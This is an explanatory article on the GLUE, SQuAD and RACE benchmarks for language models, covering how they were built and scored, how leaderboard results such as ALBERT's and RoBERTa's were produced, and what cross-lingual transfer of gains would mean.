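# GLUE, SQuAD and RACE: measuring progress in language models, and whether the gains hold beyond English

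## Pre-trained language models and the tests used to compare them

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text which words are likely to appear in a given context. From about 2018, researchers who wanted a program to classify text or answer questions about it usually started with such a model and adapted it to the task. They compared results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a fixed scoring rule. Until about 2021, most announcements of progress relied on three English benchmarks. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), the General Language Understanding Evaluation, combines nine tasks, most of which involve judging how two sentences relate. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, began as more than 100,000 questions that paid online workers wrote about Wikipedia passages, each with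 an answer that a system can copy from the passage. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) contains nearly 100,000 multiple-choice questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Pre-training means training a model on large amounts of unlabelled text before giving it any particular task. For example, the training program might hide the word "fog" in the sentence "The ferry left late because of the fog." The model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make "fog" slightly more probable next time. Nobody has to write down the right answer because the text already contains it, so the model can train on billions of words.

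BERT, a model from Google, made this method standard. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, and had it predict 15% of the words or word fragments in each passage. The program replaced most of these with a blank, but it replaced one in ten with a random word and left another one in ten unchanged, because blanks would never appear in the model's later tasks. The model was also trained to predict whether two stretches of text were adjacent in the original.

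Fine-tuning is further training of the pre-trained model on labelled examples of one task. One such task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. A labelled example might pair the ferry sentence with "The ferry left on time" and the label "contradiction". Devlin and colleagues added one small output layer to BERT, which turns the model's internal numbers into a choice among the labels, and then adjusted all the parameters on thousands of such pairs. Each of their results took at most an hour of fine-tuning on a single specialised Google processor. One computationally demanding round of pre-training could therefore serve many tasks, with a separately fine-tuned copy of the model for each.

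### Why researchers wanted one general test

This way of working was new in 2018. Wang and colleagues observed that most systems that processed whole sentences were designed for one task and struggled with text unlike their training text. A record score on one task was therefore poor evidence of how a system would perform on another. In *The Natural Language Decathlon*, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) went further and argued that general models could not emerge while researchers concentrated on a single metric, dataset and task.

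*SentEval* (Conneau and Kiela, 2018) was an earlier attempt to pool the tests. It gathered more than a dozen existing datasets into one toolkit because laboratories had been preparing the same small datasets in different ways, so their results were not fully comparable. A system turns each sentence into a vector, or list of numbers, and SentEval evaluates these vectors by training a simple classifier on them. For a pair of sentences with vectors *u* and *v*, the classifier receives *u*, *v*, the absolute difference |*u* − *v*| and the element-by-element product *u* \* *v*.

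Under this restriction, the system must compress "The ferry left late because of the fog" into a vector before it processes "The ferry left on time", so it cannot compare "late" directly with "on time". Wang and colleagues pointed out that the best systems for translation, question answering and inference depended on this kind of comparison between sentences. They also objected that many SentEval tasks were closely related to sentiment analysis and that some were nearly solved. General-purpose vectors still trailed specialised systems on most tasks. In Conneau and Kiela's comparison on nine tasks, the strongest set of vectors beat the best specialised system on one and tied on another. It scored 88.2% on sorting questions by type, against 96.1% for the best specialised system.

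McCann and colleagues tried a more radical design, decaNLP, which recasts ten tasks as question answering. For translation, a system is given an English text and asked "What is the translation from English to German?" Its scores on the ten tasks are added to give a total out of 1,000. Their network, trained on all ten tasks together, reached 571.7 on the development data. It scored higher than the same network trained on each task separately at extracting relations from text (34.7 versus 15.6), but lower at translation (13.7 versus 25.5). Wang and colleagues considered the project more ambitious than their own but less immediately practical.

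GLUE accepts any system that can take a sentence or a pair of sentences and return a prediction, and it averages the system's results over its tasks. Some tasks have very little training data, as few as 634 examples, which puts systems that learn only from that data at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues expected joint training on the tasks to supply at least some of the missing knowledge, and their best jointly trained system did beat their best set of single-task systems, 70.0 to 66.5. Devlin and colleagues soon outscored both with BERT by fine-tuning the same pre-trained model separately on each GLUE task.

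### Keeping the answers back

Benchmark makers divide their items into three sets so that systems are not scored on questions whose answers they have already seen. Developers train a system on the training set, use the development set to make choices while building it, and use the test set only for the final score. Rajpurkar and colleagues divided SQuAD by article, with 80% for training and 10% for each of the other two sets, so that no test question concerns an article from the training set. Lai and colleagues set aside about 5% of RACE for development and 5% (4,934 questions) for testing, which left 87,866 questions for training.

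Separate development and test sets are necessary because choosing between versions of a system by their scores also fits the system to the data. For each GLUE task, Devlin and colleagues tried four learning rates, which set how far each correction moves the parameters, and kept the one with the best development score. The chosen version's lead is partly due to luck on those particular items, so its development score slightly overstates how good it is. A test score avoids this problem only as long as nobody uses it to choose between versions.

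GLUE's organisers keep the test labels, which are the right answers, private. Anyone can download the test sentences, run a system on them and upload its predictions to the GLUE website, which returns a score. In *Incorrect test set labels for RTE and CoLA datasets via load_dataset*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a site that hosts copies of datasets, a user reported as a fault that every test item in two GLUE tasks was labelled −1 instead of 0 or 1. The −1 is a placeholder for the missing answer.

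SQuAD's organisers are stricter and withhold the test questions as well as the answers. Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang (2017) explain in *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab* that teams upload their program and the organisers run it on the hidden set. This prevents entrants from reading the test data and labelling it by hand, which a GLUE entrant could in principle do. Keeping the programs also lets the organisers rerun old systems on new test sets.

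Not all of the test data in the three benchmarks was secret. Only four of GLUE's nine datasets had private test data, and a user in the Hugging Face discussion noticed that the test answers for another GLUE task, a set of news paraphrases, were public. RACE's test set appears to have been entirely public, since EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models, scores them directly on RACE's test questions, which it could hardly do without the answers.

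Even when a test's answers are kept completely secret, a team can learn a little about them from its scores. Suppose a team submits twenty equally good systems to a test with 1,000 items, and each system would get 80% right on an unlimited number of items. Chance alone shifts a typical score by about 1.3 points, and if the systems err independently, the best of the twenty will score more than two points above 80 on average. A team that reports only its best submission gains those points without having built a better system.

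Organisers usually respond by capping the number of submissions and rounding the scores, according to *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016). GLUE allows two submissions a day, so the twenty submissions would take ten days, and the cap slows the leak but doesn't stop it. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) called such measures "poorly understood heuristics" and proposed a scoring algorithm of the same name with theoretical guarantees. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* reports severe overfitting under the Ladder when the test sample is small. Some of GLUE's test sets are very small. The smallest has 146 items, so one more right answer raises accuracy by 0.7 points.

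### Leaderboards and records

A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their score on one benchmark, and the state of the art is the best score reported so far. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) made a typical state-of-the-art claim in *ALBERT*, which presents a leaner version of BERT whose layers all share one set of parameters. They write in the abstract that their strongest version "establishes new state-of-the-art results on the GLUE, RACE, and SQuAD benchmarks", although it has fewer parameters than the larger version of BERT.

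That sentence describes a particular moment, since Lan and colleagues compared their scores with leaderboards from mid to late September 2019. On Stanford's leaderboard for SQuAD 2.0, a version of the test that includes unanswerable questions, their ALBERT entry dates from 18 September 2019 and scored 92.2 out of 100. Seven weeks later another team passed it with 92.4, using a system built on ALBERT. The ALBERT entry from September 2019 now ranks 14th, and the leaderboard's newest entry dates from September 2023.

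A model with fewer parameters can still take more computation to run. Lan and colleagues acknowledged that this was true of their largest model, which processed its training data about three times more slowly than the larger BERT.

The ALBERT abstract does not mention English, although all three benchmarks are in English and the model was trained mainly on English books and Wikipedia. Lan and colleagues thanked a group of Chinese researchers for the training data and benchmark behind a Chinese ALBERT, but the record scores they announced were on the English benchmarks.

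### Three meanings of transfer

Readers working in Finnish or Hindi will want to know whether such gains transfer beyond English. That question can mean three things, and the examples here are hypothetical.

Cross-lingual transfer is a model's ability to do a task in one language after learning it from examples in another. For example, a model pre-trained on text in many languages, then fine-tuned only on English sentence pairs, would also classify Hindi pairs correctly. Method transfer means that a training method that raises scores in English also raises them when researchers train models for another language. For example, if a Finnish team pre-trained one model on Finnish text with BERT's method and another with ALBERT's, the ALBERT model would score higher, as it does in English. Score correlation across languages is the degree to which models that score higher in English also score higher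 in other languages. It would be high if twenty models ranked in nearly the same order by English score and by Hindi score.

The Finnish case shows the difference between transferring a method to another language and transferring a model's learned skill. ALBERT's method could work equally well in English and Finnish even if each trained model were useless on text in the other language.

Cross-lingual transfer can also occur without score correlation, and vice versa. The invented scores below are for three models that learned to sort sentence pairs into three classes from English examples only. Guessing would score about 33.

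| Model | English | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 76 | 35 |
| B | 80 | 73 | 37 |
| C | 90 | 70 | 39 |

All three models do well in Hindi, so cross-lingual transfer holds there. However, the best model in English is the worst in Hindi, so choosing a model for Hindi by its English score would lead to the wrong choice. In Swahili, the models rank in the same order as in English and the correlation is perfect, but none is much better than guessing, so even the best one is of little use.

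A strong correlation between scores in English and other languages can also hide the fact that a training method helps only in English. If larger models do better in every language, scores will rise together even when the method doesn't transfer. The gains from such methods are often small. Lan and colleagues replaced BERT's next-sentence prediction task with one on the order of two passages, which raised their average English score by about one point. If that gain were absent in Finnish, it would be hard to notice among models whose scores differ by twenty points.

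Each meaning therefore needs its own experiment. To measure cross-lingual transfer, researchers need a test in the second language but no training examples in it. To measure method transfer, they must pre-train at least two models in that language, one with the new method and one without. To measure score correlation, they need many models and two tests that measure the same thing, because a weak correlation might otherwise reflect a difference between the tests. Such tests exist for some languages. *Evaluation Benchmarks for Spanish Sentence Representations* (2022), for example, keeps SentEval's procedure and supplies equivalent Spanish datasets.

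## What GLUE, SQuAD and RACE ask and how they are scored

ALBERT scored 89.4 on both GLUE and RACE in September 2019, but the two scores measure different things. On RACE, it chose the right option for 89.4% of the questions. Its GLUE score is an average over nine tasks, some of which use measures other than the percentage of right answers.

### GLUE's nine tasks

Wang and colleagues assembled GLUE from existing datasets because researchers already considered them challenging and interesting. In eight of the nine tasks, the system labels each sentence or pair of sentences, and in the other, STS-B, it gives a rating. Several tasks depend on entailment. One sentence entails another if a reader of the first would conclude that the second is true.

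| Task | What the system must decide | Training items | Test items | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence acceptable English? | 8,500 | 1,000 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 67,000 | 1,800 | Accuracy |
| MRPC | Do these two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | 1,700 | Accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | How similar are these two sentences, from 1 to 5? | 7,000 | 1,400 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
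| QQP | Do these two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing? | 364,000 | 391,000 | Accuracy and F1 |
| MNLI | Does the first sentence entail the second, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | 20,000 | Accuracy on two sets of genres |
| QNLI | Does this Wikipedia sentence answer this question? | 105,000 | 5,400 | Accuracy |
| RTE | Does the first text entail the second? | 2,500 | 3,000 | Accuracy |
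| WNLI | Does a sentence entail a version with its pronoun replaced by a noun? | 634 | 146 | Accuracy |

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper on Google's T5 model, includes sample items from CoLA and RTE. In CoLA, whose sentences come from books and articles on linguistic theory, "John made Bill master of himself" counts as acceptable. One RTE item pairs a sentence reporting that some 3,000 inhabitants of Slovenia declared themselves ethnic Italians with the sentence "Slovenia has 3,000 inhabitants." The correct label is "not entailment", but the first sentence contains every word of the second except "has", so a system that only counted shared words would get this item wrong.

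MNLI draws its first sentences from ten genres, including fiction, government reports and transcribed speech. In one item, a speaker from St. Louis recalls that the Cardinals mostly lost, and the second sentence is "The St. Louis Cardinals have always won", so the right label is "contradiction". GLUE reports one accuracy for items from the same genres as the training data ("matched") and another for items from other genres ("mismatched").

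Wang and colleagues made QNLI from SQuAD by pairing each question with single sentences from its paragraph. One item pairs "Where did Jebe die?" with a sentence that contains the answer, on the way back to Samarkand, so the correct label is "entailment". To stop systems from relying on shared words, they chose questions for which the most similar sentence did not contain the answer, and an equal number for which a sentence without the answer came a close second.

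For STS-B, people rated how similar two sentences are. The pair "Representatives for Puretunes could not immediately be reached for comment Wednesday" and "Puretunes representatives could not be located Thursday to comment on the suit" has a rating of 3.25. Wang and colleagues treat the task as predicting a number. *On the Comparability of Pre-trained Language Models* (Aßenmacher and Heumann, 2020) describes it as a choice among five classes, which is inaccurate because ratings can be fractional.

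### Accuracy, F1 and correlation

Accuracy is the share of items that a system labels correctly. It can overstate a system's ability when one label is much more common than the other. In MRPC, for example, 68% of the pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answered "paraphrase" would be right about 68% of the time without reading any of them.

For MRPC and QQP, GLUE therefore adds F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the pairs labelled as paraphrases that really are paraphrases. Recall is the share of the real paraphrases that the system found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

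F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program can still get a high F1 by giving the same answer every time. On MRPC, always answering "paraphrase" would give a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 1, and so an F1 of 0.81, or 81 on GLUE's 100-point scale. Always answering "duplicate" would score lower on QQP, where most pairs are not duplicates.

CoLA uses a stricter measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, under which a system earns no credit for always choosing the more common label. It is calculated from four counts. TP and TN count the acceptable and unacceptable sentences the system labelled correctly, FP counts the unacceptable sentences it accepted, and FN counts the acceptable sentences it rejected.

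Matthews correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The result runs from −1 to 1, and uninformed guessing gives 0. For example, an invented test might have 700 acceptable and 300 unacceptable sentences, making it about as large as CoLA's test set (1,063 sentences, according to the dataset catalogue of the machine-learning library TensorFlow). If a system labels 630 of the acceptable sentences and 150 of the unacceptable ones correctly, its accuracy is 78%. The top of the fraction is 630 × 150 − 150 × 70 = 84,000, the bottom is about 189,800, and the correlation is 0.44. A program that accepted every sentence would have an accuracy of 70% and a correlation of 0.

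ALBERT's 69.1 on CoLA therefore does not mean it got 69% of the sentences right. The measure also shows weaknesses that accuracy on an easier task would miss. One of the simplest systems that Wang and colleagues tested averages the vectors of a sentence's words, which discards their order. It scored 80.0 on SST-2, where a few words such as "dull" can determine the answer, and 0.0 on CoLA.

For STS-B, the Pearson correlation measures how closely the system's ratings follow a straight line when plotted against the human ratings. The Spearman correlation compares only how the two sets of ratings order the pairs. Neither depends on the absolute values, so a system that rated every pair half a point too high would still score 100 on both.

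### The odd construction of WNLI

WNLI comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. One example is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A reader knows that "they" refers to the councilmen, but the grammar doesn't show it. To fit GLUE's format, Wang and colleagues replaced the pronoun with each candidate and asked whether the original sentence entails the result. "The demonstrators feared violence" therefore has the label "not entailment".

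The conversion changed the task from choosing between candidates to judging each one separately. A system can succeed at the original challenge by finding one candidate more plausible than the other, but in WNLI it can accept both or neither. Wang and colleagues warn that a WNLI score does not correspond systematically to a score on the original challenge. Hector Levesque, who proposed the challenge, wanted questions that simple tricks could not answer, and a Stanford course handout (2020) notes that WNLI is not adversarial in that sense.

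WNLI's training set has equal numbers of both labels, but 65% of its 146 test items are "not entailment", so a system that always gives that label scores 65.1. Wang and colleagues entered 65.1 for every system they tested because none did better.

The development set is misleading because some of its second sentences also appear in the training set with the opposite label. For example, suppose the training set contains "Oskar was delighted when his rival Emil announced that he had won", followed by "Oskar had won", with the label "entailment". If the development set has the same pair with "dismayed" in place of "delighted", the correct label is "not entailment". A system that has memorised the training label for "Oskar had won" will get the development item wrong.

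On WNLI, two of the jointly trained systems that Wang and colleagues tested got only 9.9% of the development items right, far below chance. Choosing the version with the best development score, as is usual, can therefore favour one that has learned less from the training data on this task.

### How nine tasks become one GLUE score

GLUE's website averages the metrics within each task, then averages the nine task scores, so every task has the same weight. *SMART* (2019), a paper on a fine-tuning method, reproduces the leaderboard of 5 December 2019 with all the metrics. It gives these results for ALBERT:

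| Task | ALBERT's results | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 69.1 | 69.10 |
| SST-2 | 97.1 | 97.10 |
| MRPC | F1 93.4, accuracy 91.2 | 92.30 |
| STS-B | Pearson 92.5, Spearman 92.0 | 92.25 |
| QQP | F1 74.2, accuracy 90.5 | 82.35 |
| MNLI | matched 91.3, mismatched 91.0 | 91.15 |
| QNLI | 99.2 | 99.20 |
| RTE | 89.2 | 89.20 |
| WNLI | 91.8 | 91.80 |

The task scores add up to 804.45. Dividing by nine gives 89.38, which rounds to the official 89.4. The same calculation reproduces the leaderboard's 80.5 for the larger version of BERT and 89.7 for T5.

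The official score is correct, but readers cannot reproduce it from the results table published with ALBERT, which gives only one figure per task. Those nine figures average about 90.5, which is too high because the table gives only the higher figure for each of the four tasks with two metrics: F1 for MRPC, Pearson correlation for STS-B, accuracy for QQP and matched accuracy for MNLI. Including the missing metrics lowers the total by 9.65 points before dividing by nine, and QQP's F1 accounts for 8.15 of those points.

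ALBERT's F1 on QQP is low mainly because of the mix of labels in the test set. Wang and colleagues note that this mix differs from the one in the training set, and we can estimate roughly by how much from ALBERT's accuracy and F1. F1 equals 2*T* / (2*T* + *E*), where *T* is the share of pairs the system correctly labelled as duplicates and *E* is the share it labelled wrongly. ALBERT's accuracy is 90.5%, so *E* is 9.5%, and an F1 of 74.2 then requires *T* to be about 13.7%. The duplicates it missed are at most another 9.5% of pairs, so duplicates make up between about 14% and 23% of the test set, compared with the 37% that Wang and colleagues give for QQP.

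When duplicates are rarer, the same number of errors reduces F1 by more. *SMART* fine-tuned a BERT model that had an accuracy of 90.9 and an F1 of 88.3 on QQP's development set. On the test set, the larger BERT had a similar accuracy, 89.3, but an F1 of only 72.1. A QQP score therefore means little unless the reader knows which metric it uses and whether it comes from the development set or the test set.

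Equal weighting also makes the 146 items of WNLI count as much as the 391,000 of QQP. One more correct answer in WNLI raises the GLUE score by 0.08 points. In the December 2019 table, the *SMART* team's best system leads ALBERT by 89.9 to 89.4. It scores 94.5 on WNLI against ALBERT's 91.8, and this difference of four items accounts for nearly two-thirds of the lead. WNLI also accounts for about 3 of the 8.9 points between ALBERT and the larger BERT. That BERT model scored 65.1 on WNLI, the same as a system that always answers "not entailment".

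### GLUE's diagnostic set

GLUE includes a diagnostic set that does not count towards the score. It contains 1,104 items in MNLI's format, which Wang and colleagues wrote by hand to illustrate particular features of language. They grouped these features under word meaning, sentence structure, logic, and knowledge of the world. The items have no training set, so researchers run a system's MNLI classifier on them.

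Wang and colleagues built the items by changing a sentence slightly and labelling the resulting pair in both directions. "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse does not hold, since the speaker may have seen hummingbirds in flight. The two sentences share almost all their words, so a system gains little by measuring their similarity.

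The metric is a version of the Matthews correlation for three labels, again multiplied by 100. The best of the first systems scored 28 overall. It scored 85 on items with universal quantifiers, apparently because words such as "all" often revealed the answer. On items that depend on whether a phrase narrows a group, it scored −26, which is worse than uninformed guessing.

On the December 2019 leaderboard, ALBERT scored 50.2 on the diagnostic set and about 91 on MNLI. The two scores are on different scales, so the gap does not measure how much harder the diagnostic items are. Wang and colleagues chose those items by hand to cover certain phenomena and did not expect the results to reflect performance in practical use. They recommend using the set to compare models and analyse their errors.

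### How workers wrote SQuAD's questions

SQuAD requires a system to find an answer in a text. Rajpurkar and colleagues ranked English Wikipedia articles by how prominently other articles linked to them, took the top 10,000, and drew 536 at random. They then discarded paragraphs shorter than 500 characters, which left 23,215 paragraphs.

They then paid online workers in the United States and Canada $9 an hour to write up to five questions on each paragraph and highlight the answers in it. They suggested spending four minutes on each paragraph. Workers had to use their own words where possible, and the web page blocked copying and pasting from the paragraph. This produced 107,785 questions with answers. Version 1.1 of the dataset has 87,599 questions for training, 10,570 for development and 9,533 for testing.

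One paragraph in SQuAD explains that precipitation is water that "falls under gravity". A crowdworker wrote the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" and highlighted "gravity" as the answer. The system must link "causes" to "under" and then select "gravity". Some answers are longer. In the development set, about a third of the answers are names of people, places and other things, another third are ordinary noun phrases, and a fifth are dates or numbers.

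The system has no list of options, so it has to consider every stretch of text, or span, in the paragraph. A paragraph of *L* words contains *L*(*L* + 1)/2 spans, which is 7,260 for 120 words. Finding the right sentence is easier than finding the exact span. Rajpurkar and colleagues' first system, a statistical model with hand-designed features, picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time but exactly matched a correct answer only 40.4% of the time.

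### Exact match and token F1

People often disagree about where an answer begins and ends, so Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two more answers from other workers for each development and test question. SQuAD compares a system's answer with all the accepted answers, called gold answers, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". It reports two metrics.

Exact match is the percentage of questions where the system's answer is identical to a gold answer. Token F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words (tokens). It combines precision, the share of words in the system's answer that also occur in the gold answer, and recall, the share of words in the gold answer that the system included.

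Suppose the gold answer is "Denver Broncos" and the system returns "the Denver Broncos team". Scoring ignores the article, and two of the remaining three words are in the gold answer, so precision is 2/3. The system returned both gold words, so recall is 1.

F1 = 2 × (2/3) × 1 / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8

The exact-match score for this question is 0. If another worker had highlighted "Denver Broncos team", the exact-match and F1 scores would both be 1, because SQuAD uses only the best score among the gold answers. It then averages each score over all questions.

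SQuAD's token F1 uses the same formula as GLUE's F1 but measures something different. GLUE computes one F1 for the whole test set from the number of pairs labelled correctly and incorrectly, while SQuAD computes an F1 for each question from the words in the answer and averages the scores.

Partial credit makes sense when answers differ only trivially. When Rajpurkar and colleagues compared people's answers with one another, most mismatches involved words that made little difference, such as "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough". That pair has an F1 of 0.67 and an exact match of 0.

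However, token F1 counts shared words regardless of their meaning or order. If the gold answer is "19 October 1512" and the system returns "19 October 1612", two of the three words match and the F1 is again 0.67, although the answer is off by a century. A high token F1 with a much lower exact match can therefore mean either that a system often starts or ends its answers in the wrong place or that many of its answers are partly wrong.

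The first results on SQuAD left much room for improvement. Choosing a span at random gave a token F1 of 4.3 on the test set, and picking the span whose surrounding words best matched the question gave about 20. The statistical model reached 51.0. These figures are for version 1.0, but results on version 1.1 are similar.

### The unanswerable questions of SQuAD 2.0

Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in its paragraph, so a system can succeed by choosing the span that looks most relevant, without checking that the text supports it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) tries to remove this shortcut by combining SQuAD 1.1 questions with 53,775 new ones that have no answer in the paragraph.

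Online workers wrote up to five unanswerable questions for each paragraph. Each question had to mention things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain something that looked like an answer. Workers also saw the existing questions, which encouraged them to write in the same style. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" and marked the Act as a plausible answer. It is wrong because the paragraph never names the treaty.

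Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 100 of the new questions. In 21, the worker had swapped a name, number or date for another, and in 20, used a word with the opposite meaning. Seven could in fact be answered from the paragraph, but a system that answered one of those correctly would get no credit.

On an unanswerable question, a system that abstains scores 1 on both exact match and token F1, and any other response scores 0. On answerable questions the rules of version 1.1 still apply, so abstaining scores 0. Of the 8,862 test questions, 4,332 are unanswerable, so a program that always abstained would have an F1 of 48.9. A system that never abstained and reached an F1 of 90 on the answerable questions would have an overall F1 of 46.0.

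A good system must therefore decide when to abstain. Let *p* be its estimate of the probability that a question has no answer, and let *f* be the F1 it expects if there is one. Abstaining scores *p* on average and answering scores (1 − *p*) × *f*, so abstaining is better when *p* is greater than *f* / (1 + *f*). With *f* at 0.8, the system should abstain once *p* exceeds about 0.44, which includes some cases where the question probably has an answer.

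In practice these estimates are imperfect. Rajpurkar and colleagues had their systems abstain when the estimate exceeded a fixed threshold, which they chose to maximize F1 on the development set.

The best of the three systems that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested fell from an F1 of 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1 to 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0. Part of the difficulty came from the way people wrote the unanswerable questions. When a program generated them instead, the best scores were at least 15 points higher. The plausible wrong answers that workers had marked also misled the systems, as intended, and about half of the systems' wrong answers on unanswerable questions matched them exactly.

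Scores on the two versions of SQuAD are not directly comparable. Besides adding questions, Rajpurkar and colleagues removed test articles for which they had no unanswerable questions. This left 28 of the original 46 articles, so even the answerable questions in the 2.0 test are a different set. The share of unanswerable questions in 2.0 rises from a third in training to about half in testing, which may be why a threshold chosen on the development set worked slightly better than taking the most probable response.

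### RACE: exam questions with four options

Teachers wrote the RACE questions to test pupils, whereas workers wrote SQuAD's questions to produce data for machines. Lai and colleagues collected 519,878 exam questions from three free Chinese websites. They removed duplicates, questions that did not have exactly four options, and anything that depended on a picture or table. One of the websites stored its answers as images, so they read these with two text-recognition programs and kept only the answers on which the programs agreed. This left 97,687 questions on 27,933 passages.

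The middle-school part, RACE-M, has 28,293 questions for pupils aged 12 to 15, and the high-school part, RACE-H, has 69,394 for pupils aged 15 to 18. Passages average 231 words in RACE-M and 353 in RACE-H. They include stories, news and advertisements, in simpler English than Wikipedia's because the readers are learning the language. Some items are ordinary questions, and others are sentences to complete. Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye (2023), in *EMBRACE*, found that a considerable number of the high-school test questions did not meet basic requirements for such tests.

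One passage tells of a young woman in an English village who hands a letter back to the mailman, saying that she cannot afford the postage. After a stranger pays for her, she explains that the letter is empty and that she had already learned from signs on the envelope that her fiancé is well and has found work. The pupil must say why she handed the letter back. The right option is that she already knew the letter's message, but another option repeats what she told the mailman, that she had no money. A system that looked for the passage's wording near the word "letter" would probably choose the wrong one.

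To find out how many questions require reasoning of this kind, Lai and colleagues asked online workers to classify 500 questions, with two workers per question, and compared the results with published figures for SQuAD.

| Type of question | RACE-M | RACE-H | RACE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question's wording matches the text | 29.4% | 11.3% | 15.8% | 39.8% |
| One sentence gives the answer in other words | 14.8% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 34.3% |
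| Reasoning from one sentence | 31.3% | 34.1% | 33.4% | 8.6% |
| Reasoning across several sentences | 22.6% | 26.9% | 25.8% | 11.9% |
| Ambiguous or unanswerable | 1.8% | 7.1% | 5.8% | 5.4% |

By this count, 59.2% of RACE questions require reasoning, compared with 20.5% in SQuAD. Some RACE questions ask for the best summary of a passage or the author's attitude, and a few need simple arithmetic, such as working out that a park open from 8 am to 5 pm is open nine hours.

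The size of the difference is uncertain because the SQuAD figures come from another team's labelling of a different sample. Rajpurkar and colleagues classified 192 SQuAD questions and found that 13.6% required combining several sentences, which is close to the 11.9% in the table. But they also reported that all their questions differed from the answer sentence in wording or structure, which is hard to reconcile with 39.8% matching the text. Labellers evidently differ on what counts as matching and what counts as paraphrasing. The evidence that RACE has more questions spanning several sentences is stronger.

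The score on RACE is accuracy. Every question has four options, so guessing is right about 25% of the time. Lai and colleagues first tried a program that combines the question with each option and looks for the stretch of the passage that shares the most distinctive words with them. It scored 32.2% on RACE and 51.5% on *MCTest*, an earlier set of four-option questions about stories for seven-year-olds, so matching words was much less useful on RACE.

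Two neural networks that had done well on other reading tests scored 43.3% and 44.1%. The word-matching program did better on the middle-school questions than on the high-school ones, 37.3% to 30.4%, but the networks scored about the same on both. Lai and colleagues found that one of the networks did no better on questions whose wording matches the text, which people consider easy, than on those that require reasoning.

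The overall RACE score pools all the questions, 71% of which come from the high-school part. ALBERT's overall score of 89.4% combines 91.2% on the middle-school test questions with 88.6% on the high-school ones.

### What each benchmark demands

The sentence "The ferry left late because of the fog" could appear in any of the three benchmarks. In GLUE, a system might receive it with "The ferry left on time" and label the pair "contradiction". In SQuAD, the sentence would be part of a paragraph about the ferry service, and the system would answer "Why was the departure delayed?" by marking the word "fog". In RACE, it might open a 300-word story about a passenger who misses a wedding, and the system would choose among four explanations of why the passenger was secretly relieved. The explanations need not use the story's words.

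| Benchmark | What the system receives | What it returns | Score without reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | A sentence or a pair | A label or a rating | 0 on CoLA and 65.1 on WNLI |
| SQuAD 1.1 | A paragraph and a question | A span of the paragraph | F1 of about 4 from random spans |
| SQuAD 2.0 | A paragraph and a question | A span, or no answer | F1 of 48.9 from always abstaining |
| RACE | A passage, a question and four options | One option | About 25% from guessing |

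The SQuAD and RACE teams disagreed about which format better tests reading. In the RACE paper, Lai and colleagues argued that when every answer is a span of the text, systems can answer many questions by matching words, and the questions can't cover a passage's main idea or its author's attitude. In the SQuAD 2.0 paper, Rajpurkar and colleagues replied that real users seldom supply a list of options, so multiple-choice data is less suitable for training the systems those users need.

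RACE can test a wider range of inferences than SQuAD, but the system only has to recognise the right answer among the options it is given. In SQuAD, the system has to find the answer itself, but only where it can be copied directly from the text. Both formats, like GLUE's labels, allow a program to score the answers, but as a result none of the three benchmarks tests whether a system can explain what it has read in its own words.

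## How state-of-the-art results were produced and reported

The best GLUE score rose from 72.8 in 2018 to about 90 by the end of 2019. Better pre-trained models account for only part of that rise. Teams also tuned their models more heavily, combined several models into one system and rewrote some of the tasks, and each of these could raise the score.

### From a pre-trained model to a leaderboard entry

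A typical entry is the one that a team from Facebook and the University of Washington made in July 2019. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept the design of the larger BERT, changed how they trained it, and then took these steps to get a GLUE score:

1. They started from a single pre-trained model with 355 million parameters.
2. They fine-tuned a separate copy for each task, with up to ten passes through that task's training examples.
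3. They tried six combinations of settings: three learning rates and two batch sizes (the number of examples the program processes before each correction).
4. They ran each combination five times and kept the one with the best median score on the development set.
5. They searched a slightly wider range of settings and combined five to seven models per task into an ensemble.
6. They uploaded the ensemble's predictions for the test set and received a GLUE score of 88.5, just above the previous record of 88.4.

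Steps 3 and 4 alone require 30 fine-tuning runs per task. The repeats are necessary because each run starts the new output layer from random numbers and shuffles the training examples, so two runs with the same settings end with different scores.

The median of several runs is a fair guide to what another team would get from one attempt. Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning the larger BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they instead ran it several times and kept the run with the best development score. The best score from several runs is higher than a typical one, and the difference grows with the number of runs.

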